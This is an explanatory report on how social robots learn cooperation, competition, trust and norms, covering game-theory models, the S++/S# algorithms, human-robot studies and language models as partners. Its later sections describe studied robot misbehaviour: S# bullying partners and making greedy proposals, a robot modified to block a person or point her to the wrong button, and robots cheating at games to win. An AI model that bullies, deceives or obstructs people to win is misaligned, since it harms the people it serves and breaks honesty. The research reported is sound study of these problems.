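# Social robots that learn cooperation, competition, trust and social norms: how to teach, test and govern them

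## What social robots learn from people, and how

A social robot has a physical body and is built to interact with people in settings such as homes, care homes, schools and streets. Researchers have worked on these robots since the 1990s, and for most of that time programmers decided how they behaved towards people, including how close to come, when to speak and when to give way. Robots have begun to learn some of this behaviour instead. A robot may learn from recordings of strangers, from an owner who guides its arm, or from stored notes about one person's habits. The people around it can then influence when it helps, when it insists, whom it believes and which local rules it follows, sometimes without meaning to teach it anything.

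Unlike a chatbot, a social robot has a body, so it can physically get in people's way, for example by blocking a doorway. Physical presence also seems to change how people respond. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which a body improved people's perceptions of an agent compared with a virtual counterpart. It also cites an experiment with a robot tutor that tailored its lessons, in which people learned more when the robot was in the room than when it was only a voice or a figure on a screen. Its evidence on trust is mixed, since some comparisons with a virtual version or a smart speaker found no difference.

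A factory robot also has a body, but it works on parts, and engineers usually keep people out of its way. When BMW tried out a humanoid at its South Carolina plant in 2025, it added safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A human shape doesn't make a robot's work social if the robot is positioning sheet metal behind a partition. Even a lidded box on wheels does social work if it has to get past pedestrians.

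### An example household, and six terms

The running example is an invented household. An 81-year-old grandmother with a failing memory lives with her daughter and son-in-law, who both work, and their two children, a 15-year-old girl and a 6-year-old boy. They lease a helper robot with wheels and arms. Indoors it tidies, carries laundry, reminds the grandmother about her tablets and fetches things for whoever asks. Most days it also goes out to collect a prescription or groceries, and on the pavement it passes neighbours who don't own it and didn't agree to its presence. The robot is invented too, because makers currently sell indoor helpers and pavement couriers as separate machines.

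Life in this household supplies an example for each of the basic terms.

- Cooperation is acting for a joint benefit at some cost or risk to oneself: the girl interrupts her homework to help her grandmother carry the shopping upstairs.
- Competition is pursuing a goal that one party can reach only at another's expense, as when both children want the last slice of cake.
- Trust is willingness to depend on another who could let one down: the grandmother leaves her spare key with a neighbour.
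- Distrust is an expectation, learned or given, that another will mislead or fail: the mother feels the bristles of the boy's toothbrush, because he has twice claimed to have brushed.
- A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as allowed or not allowed, which people keep up by reacting to violations: nobody in the house makes a noise during the grandmother's nap.
- A sanction is a reaction that marks behaviour as not allowed, from a frown to a penalty: the boy drums on the table during the nap, and his father glares at him.

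### Five routes by which behaviour changes

A robot's behaviour can change through its model, its memory or its settings. The model is the program, usually a trained network, that contains the robot's policy, which is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. The memory is a store of facts about particular people and events, which the model uses. The settings are adjustable values such as volume, speed or quiet hours. The five routes differ in which of these they change and in who controls the change.

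| Route | What changes | How fast | Who can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, trained before sale | The model | Slowly, and before delivery | The maker, and indirectly the people in its recordings |
| Demonstration | The model, which gains a skill | Within a session for a simple movement | Whoever may guide the robot: owner, carer or remote operator |
| Reward or correction | The model or a setting | After one reaction or after many, depending on the design | Anyone whose reactions the robot counts |
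| Memory of particular users | The memory | At once | The person concerned, or anyone who talks about them |
| Updates from many homes | The model, in every robot | With each release | The maker, using what many households supply |

Current products learn mostly by the first route. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, published a test of it in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had received no training. Market Business News reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained the same way but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. The result is the company's own and concerns chores, but robots presumably pick up social habits the same way. If the people in the recordings walk briskly past one another in corridors, a robot trained on them may well do the same in the home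 of an 81-year-old who is unsteady on her feet.

People can teach a robot by demonstration, most directly by taking hold of its arm and moving it through the task. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, plan to test how well people without robotics experience can do this, because most earlier evaluations took place in laboratories with a robotics experimenter present. Nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours who look after older people will teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits to a realistic test home. They will split a task into small skills, demonstrate each one and combine the skills into recipes. The learning method needs only a few demonstrations. It represents each skill as a range of possible movements around an average, which it can adjust when an object such as a cup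 or box is in a new place. Participants can watch the robot replay what it has learned or preview the movement in augmented reality. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes and how accurately the teachers estimate its performance. They have no results yet.

Reward and correction work by trial. The robot acts, and its learning treats some reaction as evidence that it did well or badly (the learning signal). The policy then shifts a little. The simplest version keeps a score V for each option and, after a reaction worth r, applies

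V ← V + α(r − V),

where α sets how much a single reaction counts. Take some illustrative numbers. The robot interrupts the grandmother's television programme to mention her tablets, each scolding counts as −1, α is 0.2 and the score starts at 0. One scolding brings the score to −0.2 and five bring it to about −0.67, by which time some other option, such as waiting until the programme ends, will probably have the better score. The arithmetic is the same whether or not she is right to be cross. It is also the same if the scolding comes from the six-year-old, who has discovered that shouting makes the robot go away.

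Companies have reason to prefer a more careful teacher, such as a remote operator. Coco Robotics' *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* describes algorithms the delivery firm is developing to turn every operator takeover into a training signal. Takeovers are informative because they show when the robot was in trouble and what a person did instead.

A robot can store a record of one person's preferences, traits and habits, and behave differently towards that person because of it, without any change to its underlying model. Andriella and colleagues use the word personalisation only for this. They distinguish it from customisation, where the owner picks a voice or a reminder frequency, and from adaptation, where the robot responds to the moment, for instance by lowering its voice in a noisy room, and need not remember anything afterwards. Because a brochure can call all three learning,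 a buyer can ask what is different about the robot a week later and what experience caused the difference.

A robot can add to its memory quickly because it can store what a person says in a single sentence, but that sentence may be false. laSexta's *Una solución a la soledad* features a Barcelona woman whose robot asks whether she has done her exercises. She says yes, then cheerfully tells the reporter she lied. If the robot stores her answer, it will have false information about her health, even though she seems the most natural person to ask. Too little information is also a problem. Andriella and colleagues warn that a system with hardly any data about a newcomer may fall back on stereotypes.

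A robot also needs to meet a person repeatedly to build a useful record of them. The helper robot could build a detailed picture of the grandmother over some months, but it will have no such picture of a man it passes once on the pavement, and it must treat him as it treats pedestrians in general. Outdoors, then, the robot relies almost entirely on its general model and on updates to it.

Those updates are the fifth route. The maker collects data from many homes or streets, trains a new version of the model and sends it to the whole fleet. The American-Norwegian company 1X plans to improve its home humanoid NEO this way. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, every session in which a remote employee guides a NEO through a task also improves the model that all NEOs run on. The company's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which 2026 buyers supply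 data from their homes, although sharing is optional. A family that declines may still receive a version trained on other families' data, so its robot could become brisker overnight even though nobody in the house taught it anything.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Production figures for humanoids are a poor guide to how many robots operate among people. Global Times (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, that officials expected over 100,000 for the full year, and that the government has proposed an ethics standard for them. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 shipments in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the difference between production and shipments, and neither shows where the robots are used. Most robots in use are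 still single-purpose factory units, which number about five million.

NEO is among the first humanoids offered to private households. 1X (2026) announced in April that full-scale production had begun in California, that customers had bought the first year's capacity of over 10,000 units in five days, and that shipments to customers would start during 2026. At that time, the factory's robots were going to the company's laboratory and internal home tests. Buyers can reserve a NEO, priced at $20,000, with a refundable $200 deposit, so an order does not guarantee a delivery. In the autumn, Market Business News still described the deliveries as company plans.

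NEO can do only simple tasks alone. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, it can open a door, for example, but a task of more than 30 seconds is probably too much. For anything harder, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who steers the robot with a virtual-reality headset while lights at its ears change colour. The employee sees the home through the robot's cameras, which reduces the owner's privacy. In an early press trial that SMARTmania describes, even with a person controlling it throughout, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The Chinese maker Unitree likewise tells customers that most tasks will need remote operation. When such a robot steps tactfully around a grandmother, an employee in the United States may be controlling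 it.

Simpler companion robots have progressed further. laSexta reports that Barcelona's city council has bought 600 robots, 500 for private homes and 100 for public facilities. The model in the pilot, ARI, reminds its user to take tablets and keep appointments, finds recipes, plays chess and raises an alarm after a fall. In a small test, one user staged a fall in her flat. The robot detected it unaided and raised the alarm, and somebody telephoned her.

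The robotic seal Paro has long been used in care homes as a companion for people with dementia. *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a talking doll that encourages a woman in a Seoul nursing home to eat and take her medicine, and a humanoid that serves as companion and alarm clock in a Chinese residence. These are press anecdotes and don't show how common such machines are. Better evidence comes from a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in later life, published in *Geriatric Nursing* and summarised by Market Business News. It reported benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety.

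Coco runs about 1,000 delivery robots and makes roughly 1,000 deliveries a day in Los Angeles, and its competitor Serve Robotics has built more than 2,000 machines, according to HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*. These robots mostly drive themselves, while people monitor them remotely and step in at difficult spots. Some residents find them charming, but others complain that they take up the pavement and obstruct wheelchairs.

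Until recently Serve relied on navigation rules that its engineers wrote by hand. Late in 2026 it presented a model trained on its own fleet's deliveries, which uses cameras and laser sensors to interpret social signals and the intentions of people nearby. Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a machine-translated Reuters story, reports the company's claim of a third fewer human interventions and speeds over 50% higher in crowded places. The drop in interventions is hard to judge without the starting number. Both figures also measure efficiency, and they could improve either because the robots read pedestrians better or because pedestrians have learned to get out of the way.

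### How much products learn after delivery

Robot pets were the first social robots said to learn from their owners. In *Beyond Tasks*, Menik and Jayalath (2026) say that Sony's robot dog AIBO had learning mechanisms that changed its behaviour over time, but they judge that the behaviour of AIBO and two later companions, MiRo and LOVOT, comes largely from what engineers designed. They list continuous learning from people during long deployments as an open research problem. *Meet LOVOT* (Gulf News, 2026) gives the more confident account of LOVOT's creators, in which the robot's responses change with its interactions until it has an individual personality. Both accounts could be right. If designers wrote 30 behaviours, for example, and interactions adjusted a few stored values that set how often each one appeared, the owner would see a character develop even though the robot never did anything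 outside the 30.

The Chinese carmaker Chery makes a larger claim for MoBo, a humanoid the height of a three-year-old. Antena 3's *Chinezii lansează un robot umanoid copil, care promite să pună capăt singurătății* reports that Chery designed it to learn its owner's habits and adapt to them, and that in a demonstration it reminded older people about medicines and recited stories from the owner's past. The demonstration shows at most that MoBo can recall information, because an audience cannot tell whether it learned the stories over weeks of living with the owner or staff loaded them the day before.

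Pavement robots probably come closest to learning social behaviour from the public, because giving way is a social skill and passers-by supply the data. However, each robot receives what was learned as a new version of the company's model, which may suit some cities better than others. Lichtenberg (2025), drawing on a presentation by a delivery-robot executive, described a form of culture shock when the robots moved from the American West Coast to the East.

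If the family received its robot today, it should therefore expect a general model from the factory, a memory that starts to fill during the first days, and an occasional update. The public claims for NEO, LOVOT, MoBo and Serve's couriers include no test in which a delivered robot learned from its own household when to help, whom to distrust or which norms apply while the grandmother naps, so evidence for those abilities has to come from research.

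## Teaching a robot to cooperate

Before a robot can learn when to help, its maker has to define what counts as a good result. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, offers small models for this. The useful ones here are social dilemmas, in which two parties get the best joint result by cooperating, but each has some reason not to.

### Choosing the game

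In the prisoner's dilemma, the reason is temptation. Suppose the 15-year-old girl and the helper robot can each clear the table after dinner or do something else. The payoffs are a standard set, also used in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018). Each cell lists the robot's payoff first.

| | Girl clears | Girl leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot clears** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
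| **Robot leaves it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the girl does, the robot scores higher by leaving the table uncleared (defecting) than by clearing it (cooperating). It gets 5 rather than 3 if she clears, and 1 rather than 0 if she doesn't. If she clears with probability x, the learned score V settles near 3x for clearing and near 1 + 4x for defecting, which is larger for every x. A robot that learns to maximise its immediate reward therefore learns to defect, however often she clears. If she learns the same way, they each end up with 1, although they would each get 3 if both cleared.

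Risk is the obstacle to cooperation in the stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) turned this into a game with LEGO pieces in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*. A robot and a child each start with three pieces and choose either to play them all or to keep them all.

| | Child plays | Child keeps |
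|---|---|---|
| **Robot plays** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Robot keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Nobody gains by letting down a willing partner, since keeping earns 3 and playing together earns 5. If the chance that the child will join in is x, playing earns the robot 5x on average and keeping earns it 3, so the robot does better by cooperating when x is above 0.6.

A robot's maker should work out whether a task resembles a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation needs different support in each. Carrying a wardrobe downstairs is a stag hunt, because neither the robot nor the father gains by letting go halfway. A clear signal that the robot is ready may be all they need. Clearing the table is a prisoner's dilemma, so leaving the work to the other has to have consequences.

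Living together can give a robot a reason to cooperate. Suppose the girl helps clear the table every evening until the robot first leaves it all to her, and then never clears it again. A robot that never clears gets a reward of 5 on the first evening and 1 on each later evening, while one that cooperates gets 3 every evening. Both have 6 after two evenings, but after three the cooperating robot leads by 9 to 7.

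Many learning algorithms fail to learn this, or learn it too late to be useful in a home. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) ran several algorithms, each against a copy of itself, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some quickly settled on defection. Others usually learned to cooperate, but only after thousands of rounds, and at one dinner a day a thousand rounds would take nearly three years. Most such algorithms also occasionally try random actions to learn their results. Oudah and colleagues warn that a person may read this as bad faith or stupidity and stop dealing with the robot.

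Rewarding the robot for the total that it and the girl achieve would work with the payoffs in the first table. The joint payoff is 6 if both clear, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so the robot would clear every time. However, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, object that an agent often has no access to what others gain, and that selfish partners can exploit agents trained this way.

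The best-known form of reciprocity is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It did well in tournaments because it starts by cooperating, is easy to understand, retaliates and forgives. A real chore has no single "last move" to copy, so Eccles and colleagues gave some simulated agents an extra reward for matching how much good or harm their partners did them. Purely selfish learners that trained alongside these agents became more cooperative. When training continued without the reciprocating agents, the selfish learners went back to free-riding. The study involved no people, but the relapse suggests that a robot should keep reciprocating after cooperation is established.

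### S++ and S#, step by step

The S++ algorithm can reach cooperation within tens of rounds instead of thousands. S# (pronounced "S sharp") is the same algorithm with speech. Crandall and colleagues describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows.

1. From a description of the game, the program computes a set of candidate strategies. Most rest on a possible deal between the players, and the deals range from very good for the robot to very good for the partner. For each deal there is a strategy that just keeps to it, and another that also punishes a partner who breaks it until the breach no longer pays. The set also includes a cautious strategy that secures the best guaranteed payoff, and a learner that models the partner and looks for the best reply.
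2. The program calculates each candidate's potential, the average payoff it could bring if the partner went along.
3. It compares the potentials with its aspiration level, α, which is the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. Only candidates whose potential is at least α stay in the running.
4. It picks one of these and follows it for m rounds.
5. It moves α towards R, the average payoff of those rounds, and starts again from step 2:

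α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly α moves.

In the dinner table example, illustrative settings are α = 4, λ = 0.9 and m = 5. One possible deal, in which the girl clears every evening and the robot every other evening, gives the robot 4 on average and the girl 1.5, slightly more than the 1 she gets when nobody clears. Joint clearing has a potential of only 3, so at first the program doesn't consider it. If the girl refuses the lopsided deal and the robot averages 1 for five evenings, its aspiration drops to about 2.8. This is below 3, so the program starts to consider joint clearing. If the girl then joins in, the robot earns more than its aspiration and keeps to the arrangement.

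Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms in a large set of two-player games, and only S++ was among the best on all six measures. Cooperation with people was harder to establish. In a first study, S++ and a human cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of humans didn't cooperate consistently either.

S# adds non-binding messages. When it picks a strategy, it announces the deal, including a threat if the strategy involves punishment, and later it comments on what the partner did. If the partner proposes a deal that could meet S#'s aspiration, S# considers only strategies that fit it. A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from a partner who keeps breaking them. It also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals.

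In the final study, 66 people played three games through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or a program. Letting players talk doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Pairs of S# programs cooperated even more. Crandall and colleagues attribute much of this gap to people breaking spoken promises and abandoning cooperation that was already working. Abandoning it nearly always left the person who did so worse off.

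What the robot talks about matters a good deal. Oudah and colleagues had a Nao, a small humanoid robot, speak to players on behalf of a version of S++. It only reacted to what had happened when it played with 12 people, but also announced plans to another 12. In a block-sharing game, nine of the 12 who heard plans reached the most profitable arrangement, compared with three or four of those who heard only reactions. Saying "great!" or complaining of unfairness does little to help a partner predict what the robot will do next.

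The Nao's set of phrases included insults, and S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did. Before offering such a system to older people, a maker would want politer phrases and would have to check that they work equally well.

### The Block Dilemma

*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of how S# can fail. In its game, the Block Dilemma, two players take turns picking from nine blocks of different shapes and colours until each has three. A set is valid if its blocks share a colour, share a shape or have nothing in common. A valid set earns the player the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and any other set loses the player money.

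Oudah and colleagues used an earlier version with simple point values: 40 for the squares together, 10 for the triangles and 18 for a fully mixed set. Players who take turns having the squares average 25 points each per round, compared with 18 if both settle for mixed sets. But whoever gives up the squares first gets 10 instead of 18 and has to rely on the other player to give them up later. Whiting and colleagues call turn-taking efficient cooperation and the safer arrangements aloof cooperation, because in those the players hardly need to deal with each other.

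In the first of their four studies, 40 people played in pairs for 15 rounds. Half the pairs could talk freely. The other half had to stay silent, and blinders kept them from seeing each other's faces. None of the ten silent pairs took turns with the squares. They mostly chose aloof cooperation and earned $0.67 per person per round, against $1.08 for the pairs who talked. Talking helped people discover the better arrangement and enforce it. In one pair, a player kept taking the squares because he picked first. His partner wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation might be a good idea, then retaliated in the next round so that neither got a valid set. They took turns from then on.

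In the second study, S# played against itself, and a lack of communication made much less difference. The programs often learned to take turns without communicating and almost never settled for aloof cooperation, although one program bullied the other more often than people did.

In the third study, Tibor, a Sawyer robot with a screen for a face and a gripper for the blocks, played 15 rounds with each of 45 people. They could always speak to it using a fixed list of phrases. The researchers varied whether Tibor made statements about strategy and whether it showed a "personal touch" of facial expressions, eye movements and remarks about feelings. With neither, people and robot cooperated in about a quarter of rounds, and many rounds ended in fights in which both lost money. The cooperation rate was more than twice as high in every other condition. Statements about strategy increased turn-taking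 the most, and they raised the human's earnings from $0.46 to $0.76 a round and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04.

Of the 45 people, 36 proposed or accepted the better arrangement at some point. Among the pairs that discussed it, 23 of 28 reached it when the robot gave signals, compared with three of eight when it didn't. One person offered Tibor turn-taking and acted on the offer, but the robot tried to bully him or her. Two others offered it and then wouldn't hand over the squares when the robot's turn came. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could discuss strategy, Tibor proposed that it should always have the squares. Human players made an equally greedy proposal in only four. Across all conditions, Tibor earned $0.90 a round and its partners earned $0.61.

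The fourth study tested whether people simply don't cooperate with robots. It repeated the silent human game with ten new participants, whose human partner secretly picked the blocks S# chose. The results were much like those with the silent robot. Fights were significantly more common than between ordinary pairs of people, and overall cooperation was lower, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.087). This makes S#'s strategy more likely to be the main cause, but a study of ten participants can't rule out some prejudice against machines.

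The fault is in step 3 of the cycle. While the aspiration level is high, S# excludes aloof cooperation because it falls below that level, however safe and fair it is. A cautious person who can't see what the partner intends chooses the safe option, while the robot keeps pursuing the squares. By the time its aspiration level has dropped far enough, the two may have been fighting for several rounds. A helper robot could make the same mistake at the dinner table if it silently followed a plan for it and the girl to do the whole kitchen on alternate days. On the first evening, she would have all the work and no reason to expect the next evening off.

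Whiting and colleagues consider two solutions. A robot could predict people in detail and settle for what they will accept, but accurate predictions are hard to get outside well-studied situations, and the robot would give up gains that both sides could have had. They lean towards the second solution, a robot that still argues for the better arrangement but takes risk and fairness into account. A home robot can easily combine the two if it starts with the safe split and proposes taking turns once that is working.

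### Reciprocity and the robot's reputation

Direct reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you. In *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers*, Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) looked for it in 96 people who invested play money alongside a Nao robot. The person and the robot each chose a sum, saw the other's choice and could revise their own, and they lost money if their final sums differed. One robot moved towards the person's figure, and a second stayed close to its own. The researchers reported that people reciprocated. The scoring may exaggerate the effect, though, because a round also counted as cooperative when the person kept their first figure and the robot had matched it, which the second robot hardly ever did.

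With indirect reciprocity, people respond to how the robot has treated somebody else. The six-year-old may refuse to help the robot because he saw it ignore his grandmother. He would be acting on the robot's reputation, which is what people expect of it from seeing or hearing how it treated others.

Neto and colleagues tested this with the LEGO stag hunt and 131 children aged 8 to 10 at one school. Each child first watched Dash, a small wheeled robot, play with another child whom the researchers had asked to cooperate. Dash either said it would play and pushed its pieces forward, or said it wouldn't and stayed put. Then the watching child played. The analysis excludes 15 children who had not cooperated in the demonstration game as asked, leaving 116. Of those who had seen Dash cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it defect. A researcher outside the room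 operated the robot, so the experiment shows how children judge a robot's conduct, not what a robot can learn.

Neto and colleagues studied the learning in simulation. In each round, the robot meets a new child who has watched the previous round. The child cooperates with probability 0.81 if the robot cooperated in that round and 0.36 if it defected. A robot with a good reputation therefore earns 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 pieces on average by cooperating, compared with a certain 3 by defecting. With a bad reputation, it earns an average of only 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 by cooperating.

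So a robot that has just defected has to accept a lower reward at first to repair its reputation. Its first cooperative round brings 1.8 and each later one 4.05. Over two rounds, cooperating brings 5.85, slightly less than the 6 it would get by defecting twice. Over three rounds, cooperating brings 9.9 and defecting 9. A robot that plans at most two rounds ahead never switches to cooperating, because defecting always brings more within the rounds it considers.

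The algorithms in the simulation are bandit learners, simple trial-and-error programs that don't plan ahead. They repeatedly choose between options, and their only feedback is the reward from the option they chose. Each algorithm ran 500 times, with 2,000 rounds per run.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Rounds in which it cooperated | What its cooperation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Takes the option with the best average so far, but picks at random in 1 round out of 128 | About 95% | At least 60% of children answering cooperation with cooperation |
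| UCB1 | Adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried | About 93% | Some children cooperating even after a defection |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the higher | About 60% | A larger gain from joint cooperation than the game offers |

Two of the three algorithms learned to cooperate without planning ahead. Neto and colleagues report that ε-greedy starts optimistically, and a learner that begins by cooperating soon has a good reputation and averages about 4.05 pieces per round. If it begins by defecting, a single round of cooperation brings only 1.8 pieces on average, because the child has just seen it defect, so cooperation looks like a mistake. S++ can avoid this problem because it follows a strategy for several rounds before evaluating it. Three cooperative rounds in a row average 3.3 pieces per round, more than the 3 from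 defecting.

The ranking of the three algorithms is less reliable than the percentages make it look. Neto and colleagues tuned ε-greedy and UCB1 to cooperate as much as possible at exactly these payoffs, but started Thompson sampling from neutral beliefs. In the simulation, every child also sees the last round and never meets the robot again. In a family, by contrast, the same few people deal with the robot every day and miss much of what it does with the others.

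### Language models as partners

Robot makers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to let robots talk and plan. So it matters how these models behave in repeated games with people. The experiments so far, however, have used screens rather than robots.

The most informative study is *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most people played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One free-form chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, but the gap was no longer statistically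 significant by the last three games.

One chat was probably enough because the model was predictable. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always started it, and the model then punished for longer than people did. A home robot that copied this would punish a small lapse for too long, such as a 15-year-old forgetting the dishes once.

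Conversation may also explain why other studies found less cooperation. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), a paper on AI in markets for expert services, cites an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people were less generous and cooperative once they knew the other player was GPT. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues that included conversation, in which people and a language model cooperated at high rates if the prompt told the model to care about fairness. Telling the model to be cooperative worked less well.

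Language models are weaker when partners have to settle on one of several equally good arrangements, such as who goes first through a doorway. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites work by Akata and colleagues in which models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that need coordination. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people and GPT-5 described abstract figures to each other for 50 rounds but didn't form shared conventions, though both can learn to form them with their own kind. A household robot may therefore fail to pick up a family's own name for the cupboard under the stairs.

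A maker also can't assume that one model will behave like another. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with records of human play. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Updates can also make models less cooperative. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take the larger share and end the game. GPT-5.4 always took the larger share from the third decision onwards, without the cooperative pattern found in models released only months earlier.

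### Signs of failed cooperation, and what to do

A household will see only the effects of a robot's payoffs and aspiration levels. Of the remedies below, announcing plans has the best support from experiments with people and physical robots. The others are inferred from how the algorithms work, so a maker should test them before relying on them.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and person keep getting in each other's way, and neither finishes | The robot is silently holding out for the most efficient arrangement | Have it say what it will do before it acts, and start from a safe, even split |
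| Things run smoothly, but one side does most of the work | The candidate strategies include lopsided deals, and the person has given in | Remove those deals, and keep a record of who does what |
| People agree to a plan and the robot does something else | Its speech and its choice of action come from separate parts of the program | Generate each promise from the strategy the robot has actually selected |
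| One missed chore leads to days of refusal | Punishment lasts too long | End it once the breach has stopped paying, and have the robot say so |
| People who have never dealt with the robot decline to help it | They have seen or heard how it treated someone else | Have it cooperate at least three times running, where others can see, before its learning judges the result |
| The robot is helpful one day and not the next, for no visible reason | It is trying actions at random in order to learn | Limit such trials to harmless choices, and announce changes of plan |
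| Cooperation drops straight after an update | The new model plays differently | Run the same games on old and new versions before release, and return to the old one if cooperation falls |

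## Limiting how a robot competes, and how people exploit it

The helper robot can end up competing with people in three ways, and its maker should handle each differently. The first is competition that people want. When the robot plays draughts with the grandmother after lunch, she would be bored if it didn't try to win. The second comes with the task. In the evening, the robot and the girl's electric scooter both need the only free socket in the hall, so somebody has to wait, and the maker can only decide who. The third is an unintended by-product of rewarding the robot for speed, and the maker should remove it. On the pavement, for example, the robot may have learned that people get out of the way if it keeps rolling towards them.

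Giving a robot a competitive goal can be enough to make it obstruct people. Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* describes a game in which a person must pick the correct button. The experimenters modified the code of a robot designed to behave ethically so that it tried to win the game itself. When the person headed for the correct button, the robot blocked her path. Another modification made the robot aggressive, so that it pointed her towards the wrong button instead of trying to win. The experimenters chose these goals, but a maker can introduce one by accident, much as S# came to bully its partners because it started with a high aspiration level.

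Limiting the robot's competitiveness solves only half the problem, because some people will take advantage of a robot that always gives way.

### A good opponent

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues cite an experiment with the humanoid ASIMO in which men were more engaged in a task when they competed with the robot, but found it less socially desirable than a cooperative one. In their own experiment, people competed with a robot for money at dull, work-like tasks. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *When It's Humans Versus Robots, People Don't Like to Lose* (2019), participants preferred robots that performed poorly to those that performed well. The robot's performance also affected how participants saw their own abilities. The size of the prize made no significant difference to how well they did, which surprised the researchers.

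For the draughts games, this suggests setting the robot to a level the grandmother can beat fairly often. She should know that the robot has levels and which one it is using, because a robot that secretly plays badly is deceiving her, even if the intention is kind. The maker should also keep the reward for winning at draughts out of the learning that governs chores. Otherwise the robot might apply what it learns from beating her to its chores.

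### How people read a cheating robot

In a 2010 experiment at Yale by Short and colleagues, people played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that either played fairly, claimed to have won when it had lost, or changed its hand gesture after seeing theirs. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, report that people spoke more to the cheating robots and were more inclined to credit them with a mind. The effect was larger when the robot changed its gesture, which looks like an attempt to win, than when it only made a false claim, which could be a fault in its vision.

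Litoiu and colleagues tested this in 2015 by varying who gained from the cheating. Their robot cheated to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent, something that acts intentionally, when it cheated to win than in any other condition. The robot broke the same rule in all four conditions, so rule-breaking alone can't explain the difference. They took the difference as evidence of a "cheating detector", an evolved sensitivity to being exploited. A simpler possibility is that people look for somebody to blame when they lose.

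Yasuda and colleagues tested whether other rude behaviour would have the same effect as cheating. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a Nao robot that a person controlled from outside the room. Depending on the player's group, the robot responded to its first two losses in the middle ten rounds by cheating (changing its gesture to win), swearing, insulting the player or, in the control group, stretching its hand. People who heard it swear or insult them were mostly amused, while cheated players showed more anger, confusion and surprise. Cheated players also spoke 35% of all their words in those two rounds, compared with 15% for insulted players, 10% for those who heard swearing and 7% for the control group. Afterwards, cheated players were significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent. They didn't differ significantly in this from players who heard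 swearing or insults, so it's still unclear whether cheating is a special case.

Cheating badly damages trust in a robot, but a maker might still find it tempting because a cheating robot gets people talking. A robot rewarded for holding a user's attention could learn to cheat for the same reason. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, showed people videos of a game of Battleship in which a human or a Nao robot sometimes cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Among the 179 people they analysed, ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell from 5.6 to 2.4 on a seven-point scale when it cheated, and the human's rating fell about as far. Cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so, perhaps because people didn't expect a robot to be able to cheat.

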